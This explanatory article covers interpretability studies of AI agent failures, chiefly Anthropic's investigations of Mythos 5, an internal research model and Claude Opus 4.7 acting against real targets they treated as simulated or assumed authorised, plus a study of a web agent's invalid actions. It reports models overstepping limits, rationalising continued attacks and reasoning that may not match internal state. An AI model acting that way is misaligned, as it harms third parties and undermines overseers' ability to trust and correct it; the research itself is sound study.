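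| Its own activity weakened a reminder of the rules | Replays with the reminder at different distances | 90% stopped straight after the reminder, 40% when it came three turns earlier |
| It may have had doubts that it did not write down | Internal measurements | A signal for "real" at 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning said "simulated" |

Only the last finding depends on looking inside the model, which Anthropic did with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph describing what it seems to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. The lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

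Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That caution is justified because the autoencoder can produce unfounded output. Mythos 5 had also just been reading output from real systems, so its activations could contain information about real websites that played no part in its decisions. A useful check would be to apply the same tool to runs in a simulated environment and count how often it still labels the environment "real".

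The tools also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Some of the tools' descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model may have been writing an argument for continuing, and the tool may only have been describing that text.

Anthropic ran a better control for an internal research model involved in another incident. The model often answered that it would stop if it knew the target was real, then carried on anyway. Anthropic found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This makes it less likely that the tool reports rationalisation everywhere, but the sign was absent from 95% of the answers it was meant to explain.

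None of this identifies an internal cause, because Anthropic did not change any activations to see whether the actions followed. Its causal evidence came from changing text. That evidence was still enough to distinguish three failures that looked alike from outside:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Add evidence that the internet is real | Little change in its actions |
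| Research model | Begin its reasoning with a statement that the environment is real | It backed off in 100% of replays, against 14% with a neutral opening |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Add a notice that access is not permitted | It acted on the real target in about 23% of replays, against 69% without the notice |

Opus 4.7 had already acknowledged in its reasoning that the target was real, and more evidence of this barely affected it. It had assumed it had permission because the company's name nearly matched the one in the exercise. A developer could reasonably try different remedies for the three models, such as teaching Opus 4.7 to check who has authorised an action. For the research model, training in weighing evidence fairly might help more.

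Anthropic also looked for the root cause of biased reasoning in the training of Mythos 5 but found no single cause. Mild forms of it appeared in about 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training, so training did not seem to reward them consistently. Leaving out the exercises in accepting failure probably contributed. Adding a wider range of these exercises reduced biased reasoning but did not eliminate it, so their absence can't be the whole cause.

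### Why one past action is hard to explain

GPT-2 small always gives the same scores for the same prompt, so a researcher can reproduce any of its errors. But an incident such as the one in July is one outcome of thousands of random choices. Mythos 5's run in the September assessment lasted almost 1,900 actions, each of which affected the model's next input.

Replays show what a model tends to do from a given point, which may differ from what it did in the original run. The research model stopped attacking after it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. An account of its usual behaviour would therefore explain why it normally carries on, but its decision to stop in the original run would seem to be chance.

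Even the 5.5% is hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't know whether the model's decisions about stopping are closer to independent or closely correlated. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions in about 68% of runs (1 − 0.945²⁰). If the decisions were closely correlated, a model that kept going at one point might keep going at all of them.

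The surroundings can't be repeated exactly either. Nobody should let a model attack the same people again, so another model has to simulate the outside systems' responses. Summaries are another problem. Before the second summary in Mythos 5's run, the model almost never acknowledged a possible real-world effect when Anthropic paused the run and asked. Just after that summary, it did so about 40% of the time, so what it "believed" at that stage seems to have depended partly on what the summary kept.

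Internal measurements have an advantage because an investigator with the full transcript and the model's parameters can recompute the activations of the original run without sampling a new one. These activations can show what information was present when the model acted. To find out whether that information made a difference, the investigator still has to change it and let the run continue, which again leads to a range of possible outcomes.

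### Failures spread over many steps

Most circuit methods explain how a model computes one token from a fixed prompt. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that failures in agents often violate three assumptions behind these methods:

- A small number of components or positions produce the error. An agent's choice may instead depend on many parts of a long context.
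- The situation stays the same between runs. An agent's context grows after every action, so two steps rarely provide a matched pair for activation patching.
- Everything that matters is inside the model. A website may change between visits, so identical computations can lead to different outcomes.

A failure may also appear many steps after it began. If an agent adopts a bad plan and then carries it out competently for 50 steps, patching the last step will identify components that were working properly.

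Aghzal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that browses websites. They gave an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a task and a list of the actions available on each page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it had a sensible plan to search but tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

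The researchers first disturbed individual attention heads and MLP layers during valid actions. Some disturbances produced invalid actions, but these were often meaningless strings of characters, unlike the plausible search box. The components could therefore cause an error without being the usual source of this one. The same may have been true of OpenAI's "provocative" feature.

They then tried to repair the natural errors by strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP layers together. The best setting tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of three MLP layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the setting would correct about 60 actions and make 34 invalid, reducing the share of invalid actions from 32.6% to about 31.3%. Another setting corrected 5.9% of the invalid actions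 and made 21.7% of the valid ones invalid.

Activation patching gave a clearer but coarser result. Restoring the model's activations at the list of actions recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the valid choice, while restoring them at the task description recovered less than 0.02. The list therefore matters, but the experiment did not show which of its entries or properties cause the failure.

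The case study shows that scaling whole heads and layers works poorly on this failure in one small model. It is weaker evidence that internal methods can't explain agents. Intervening on specific directions instead of whole layers might separate the plan from the rest of the computation. Each error also occurs at a single identifiable step, which makes the case easier than an incident that develops over hundreds of actions. A developer could stop the agent from using the imaginary search box by making the program reject any action that isn't on the list, but the agent would still need a better plan.

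For longer failures, investigators could use behavioural replays to decide where to look inside the model. For example, Anthropic's reminder of the rules usually stopped Mythos 5 when it was recent but failed more often than not when it came three turns earlier. An investigator could put either the reminder or a neutral sentence of the same length at the same point in otherwise identical text, then compare the activations just before the next action. The two runs would form the matched pair needed for patching. Copying activations from the run with the reminder into the other run could then show which components carry the instruction, and whether the signal fades or something else overrides it as the model continues its task.
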